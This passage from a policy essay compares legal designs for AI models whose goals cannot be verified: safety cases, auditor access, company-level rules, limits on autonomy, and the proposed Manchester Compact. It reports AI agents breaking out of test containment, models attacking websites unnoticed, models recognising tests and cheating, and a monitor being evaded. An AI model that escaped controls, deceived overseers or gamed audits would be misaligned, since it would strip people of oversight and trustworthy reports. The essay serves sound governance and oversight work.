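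Each side could cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence for its view. OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions meant to contain them, as MIRI would expect. But OpenAI was not running its monitors on those tests, so someone who sees AI as an ordinary technology would conclude that the company should have built better controls and watched them more closely.

Separate controls also have a limit that applies even without superintelligence. The program that checks the bookkeeping model's payments can determine whether a payment is within the rules, but not why the model chose it. If the model may pay any approved supplier up to £5,000, it could favour one supplier for years without breaking a rule. Tighter rules would reduce the damage, but they would also make the model much less useful. This problem grows as firms give models more discretion, whatever the models' test scores.

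The dispute is therefore mostly about how long external controls will keep working, and much less about a model too weak to do serious harm. MIRI's argument concerns systems far more capable than people, so it gives little reason to stop the model described at the start of this section, provided its low scores are genuine. The memo refers to a coordinated halt to the AI race rather than calling for better alignment tests before release. Such a halt would restrict capabilities because nobody can verify goals.

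## What a rule about unverified goals could require

A coordinated halt is the most drastic response to goals that nobody can verify. Lawmakers who want a narrower rule have to decide who must show what, which evidence counts, and what happens if the evidence is missing. The last decision matters most because good evidence about a model's goals is usually missing. At present, a developer without it can normally carry on. Each design in the table would change this differently.

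| Design | Who must show what | What counts as evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The developer, that the risk is acceptable | An argument from low ability, strong controls or observed tendencies | Training or release stops |
| Access for auditors | The developer, that outsiders can confirm its claims | Tests, internal activity, training records and interviews | The auditor reports a failed check or lower confidence |
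| Rules for the company | The company, that it tested, monitored and made decisions properly | Its records and disclosures | The company has broken the law, whatever the model's goals |
| Limits on use, autonomy or pace | Nobody, until someone wants a limit lifted | Whatever the rule accepts as grounds for lifting it | The limit stays |

### Safety cases before training or release

Pachocki wants to turn voluntary commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these bars. He also wants developers to build up safety cases step by step as their models become more capable. He does not say how strict the bars should be.

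A safety-case rule would shift the burden of proof to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would need adequate evidence of an imminent risk to suspend a model, so a model would probably stay in use if experts disagreed about its goals. Under a safety-case rule, the same disagreement could keep the model off the market unless the developer had another argument for its safety.

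A safety case that is due only at release comes too late to prevent earlier harm, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of safety evidence before release and the weak controls on training and internal use as two separate gaps in British rules.

Pachocki's bar would apply during development, which covers the second gap. But a developer would then have to make its case for a model whose abilities it could only forecast. One solution is to require a short case before a large training run, another before staff use the model, and another before release, each justifying only the next step.

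### Opening models to auditors

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which outside checkers examine evidence from inside a model. The developer first makes a narrow claim that the auditor can check on test cases the developer does not control. Suppose it claims that its bookkeeping model reliably refuses to record invoices from invented suppliers. Besides ordinary refusal rates, it would supply three kinds of evidence:

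- **A linear probe.** The probe predicts from the network's internal activity whether a request involves an invented supplier.
- **Activation patching.** Researchers alter the activity of chosen parts of the network while the model works. If switching off a few parts makes the refusals collapse, those parts help to cause them.
- **A before-and-after comparison.** Researchers look for the same internal pattern in the model as it was before safety training. If the pattern appears only afterwards, the training probably produced it.

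An independent body would set minimum scores. For example, the probe would have to rank a random positive case above a random negative one at least 95% of the time. The auditor would repeat the work within a fixed limit on computing, inside secure hardware that keeps the model's weights sealed. It would publish the result even if the check failed.

The pilot would not verify a model's goals. It covers only claims that can be checked on a set of test cases, and "This model has no hidden goals" is not such a claim. Seth and Sankarapu's own example is a model's refusal to help make biological weapons, which is a safeguard against misuse. They think the science is too immature for a legal requirement and want the pilot to be voluntary. If it fails, they want lawmakers to narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

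Probes for deception address the problem more directly. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But when deception is rare, even that error rate can make most flags false. Suppose the bookkeeping model gives a million answers, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 of them will also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be genuine. An auditor could still use the flags to decide what to read first. A probe also has to learn from known examples of deception, so it can't be trained on examples of a goal that hasn't been found.

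Model size is another obstacle. Auditors could run probes and small-scale patching in secure hardware today on models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Seth and Sankarapu use the word "aspirational" for full patching on models with 405 billion or more weights, and for comparisons that need a copy of the model from before safety training. The pilot probably could not fully cover the most capable models.

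Seth and Sankarapu would largely revise their position if such evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests at exposing a cleverly misaligned model. Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect this, since the best tool for finding planted behaviours did not look inside the model. But they did not test this combination of methods, which is a good reason to run the pilot before writing the combination into law.

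*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine training processes, the company's use of computing power and its records of safety decisions as well as the model, and that they interview staff. It defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, its near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

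At the highest assurance level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. This would not rule out deception by the model, because a company can be honest about a model that has deceived it. The audits would cover harm from systems that pursue the wrong goal, but no assurance level would by itself confirm what a model's goals are.

Neither proposal would automatically stop a model when evidence was missing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, so a company without an audit could lose public contracts. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers could involve the government. Under Anthropic's June testing plan, an inadequate evaluation could block a company's next model.

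### Rules for the company

Another approach is to regulate what developers do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes applying the law to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The law would cover the company's risky activities as a whole, including how it trains, tests and guards its models.

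They object to laws that apply only once a model has a dangerous property, because such laws reward developers for not looking for one. A company that searched hard for misalignment and found some would take on duties that a careless competitor avoided. They also warned in 2025 that powerful models could fall below computing thresholds. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below them, but a spending threshold would cover all of Anthropic's models.

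Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without choosing among them. The lightest would require a company to disclose regularly any dangerous new capabilities or propensities it had discovered, and how it had looked for them. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent audits of the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble the supervision of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspections.

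An inspector can establish what a company did without verifying its model's goals. Suppose the law required companies to monitor every agent that might reach the internet, even in tests. An inspector could have shown from logs alone that OpenAI broke this rule before the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic broke it when its models attacked real websites unnoticed.

A company could follow every procedure and still produce a model with a hidden goal. Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, as they already do in banking and labour law, and few companies are large enough to try. Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer for smaller developers if dangerous abilities spread widely.

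### Limits while goals remain unconfirmed

Lawmakers could also accept that a model's goals are unconfirmed and restrict what it may do. A rule for the bookkeeping model might let it propose payments but require a person to release any above £5,000. It might also bar the model from editing its own logs or training its successor. Anyone who wanted a limit lifted would have to produce evidence that lifting it would be safe.

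Limits on customers' use would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that misalignment arises in training and that users, who may even be its victims, have little ability to detect it. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, compares AI with cars, for which some rules govern driving and others require seatbelts. Only the developer can prevent some harms, so the limits would have to bind it too, including when it uses the model internally.

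The hardest case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with little human direction. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), written with two other groups, urges governments to limit it. A rule would have to separate it from routine AI development, a problem that *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Jackson) addresses. The distinction is already urgent because companies depend on AI-led research, and a ban on all of it would disrupt their work. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A narrower rule might require a person to approve any change that a model proposes to its successor's training or monitoring.

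Limits on the pace of development face a different objection. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that slower, more careful development will not do enough to reduce the long-term risk. The researcher writes that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to see how the models behave when they believe nobody is watching. If so, slowing development would not produce better evidence from models' behaviour.

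That is a strong argument against slowing down only to run more of the same tests, but a weaker one against a delay in which companies improve their security or build monitors that read a network's internal activity. The researcher also goes too far in expecting future experiments to reveal "almost nothing new" about unconstrained models. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's recognition that it was being tested, it found some behaviour that ordinary tests had missed.

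### A standard that nobody can meet

In a letter dated November 29, the AI Security Institute (2026) told the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. As critics of these rules say, a law that demanded such assurance would ban every new model.

A law could instead limit the total risk and let the developer choose how to stay below the limit. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the model is certainly able to cause one, and the regulator assumes a 50% chance that it would try. The safeguards may then fail at most 0.2% of the time. Showing this would be demanding but not impossible. If testers made about 1,500 independent, realistic attempts to defeat the safeguards and never succeeded, that would support a failure rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence.

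However, the attempts would have to be as good as the model's own. A METR staff member's best attack on Anthropic's monitoring almost always escaped detection. A developer whose monitoring had such a weakness would fail the standard but could repair its safeguards and apply again. If no repair worked, the rule would, as intended, stop the model for inadequate safeguards.

The other designs can avoid this problem if lawmakers choose their demands carefully. Requiring Brundage and colleagues' third assurance level today would amount to a ban, but requiring the first would not. Companies can already keep records and monitor their agents. Limits on autonomy require no proof, although very tight ones would remove much of the reason to buy an autonomous model.

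### Training models to pass

Any test that decides whether a company can release a model gives the company a reason to train the model to pass it. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to display tidy internal patterns that do not make it safer in real use. They would use three kinds of evidence because it is harder to fake all three together. A model could still recognise the audit without any help from its developer. Faisal reports that when the AI Security Institute evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs.

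The law could forbid developers from training on the auditor's test cases or on readings from internal monitors, and auditors with access to training records could check that they had complied. Those records would also help auditors catch accidents, such as the error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to Anthropic's reward software. An auditor who tested only the finished model would probably have missed that error.

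Safety cases are easier to game, because the developer chooses which evidence to present. A regulator could require developers to include failed tests and the training data behind successful ones. A fixed limit on autonomy is the hardest to game, since there is no test to pass until someone asks to lift the limit.

### Certificates and false confidence

The *Personal Statement* predicts that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". An official certificate could make this more dangerous by leading customers to relax their own checks. A pass is weak evidence if a misaligned model would have recognised that it was being tested, but a certificate that recorded only the pass would not show that weakness.

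Brundage and colleagues would make auditors state their level of assurance and their assumptions for each conclusion. A conclusion would lapse automatically once an important assumption behind it stopped being true. A certificate for the bookkeeping model might rest on the assumptions that it makes payments of up to £5,000 and that a clerk reviews them. If the firm raised the limit to £50,000 or dismissed the clerk, the certificate would lapse.

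Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state how much behavioural tests can establish, and to treat claims about hidden goals separately from claims about limited abilities. An auditor could then certify a model's safeguards and state in the same certificate that its goals were unconfirmed. Some customers would ignore the warning, but they already rely on reassurances from the companies, such as Anthropic's rating of "low", so a qualified certificate from an outsider would usually be an improvement.

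Rules for the company pose the same danger, because people may mistake a spotless compliance record for a sign that its model is safe. The danger is smaller with limits on autonomy, since customers who have to approve a model's payments are reminded daily not to trust it completely.

### Auditors who depend on the companies

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives a recent example of outside evaluators depending on a company for evidence. Anthropic commissioned a METR report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence, which might have helped competitors. The AI Security Institute, a government tester, also relies on companies' goodwill and cannot compel them to share their models, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri,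 2026).

An auditor can depend on a company and still criticize it. METR, for example, publicly concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its February risk ratings. But a legal system cannot rely on every auditor being willing to offend the company that pays it or gives it access.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor. They also propose a body that would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of US public companies. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so some could gain from the business compulsory audits would create, although the recommendations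 would also restrict those organisations.

Lawmakers could go further and let a regulator assign each auditor, with a levy on all large developers paying the fees. The auditor would then have less to lose by writing a critical report. It would also need a legal right of access, which the House of Commons committee found does not exist in Britain. Safety cases need the same protection if private auditors review them. Limits on autonomy depend less on auditors, but someone still has to check that companies follow them.

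### The Manchester Compact and human control

Governments have started to agree on principles but have not settled on any of these designs. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their statement, which Finland's president posted as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently circumvented testing safeguards.

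On November 30 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact's core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. The first contains three promises about control, the second and third cover openness and independent checks, and the fourth concerns public benefit and misuse.

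A promise of control means little unless some observation could show that a government or company had broken it. The published text does not specify any such observations, but it is possible to work out what they might be.

| Promise | Evidence that would count against it | Can anyone check now? |
|---|---|---|
| AI "does what we want" | A model knowingly breaks an instruction | Single failures can be proved, but their absence cannot |
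| People can "tell when it is going wrong" | Monitors miss misbehaviour that testers planted, or staff discover an incident months later | Yes |
| People can "step in" | Agents keep working after an order to stop, or copies survive elsewhere | Yes, through drills |
| Developers are open about risks | A developer knew of a serious incident and did not report it | Partly, with access to records or a whistleblower |
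| Independent experts can check | A developer withholds evidence that its safety claim depends on | Yes, if the experts know that it exists |

Read literally, the first promise is already broken, because even the best model on Gray Swan's tests sometimes cheated. If the promise allows occasional failures, the compact needs limits on their number and severity. Otherwise supporters could dismiss any incident as an exception.

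The promise about detection is easier to turn into a standard. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts the AI Security Institute had it review, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought. Companies increasingly use models to monitor other models, so a standard could set a maximum miss rate for any monitor a company relies on.

"Control" also needs a definition. Otherwise a developer could claim to control any model it can switch off. The compact could adopt the EU code's definition, which also covers whether people can reliably direct the model.

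A model could pass every check in the table and still have a hidden goal that it had not yet acted on. The compact would therefore do more to limit the damage from unverified goals than to verify them. That is reasonable while the government's experts know of no way to verify a model's goals.

Such a rule would also need enforcement. The House of Commons committee wants new legislation, but Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on December 14 and 15. If those standards contain no pass marks, a government could sign the compact without changing anything, and nobody could prove it had broken its promise.
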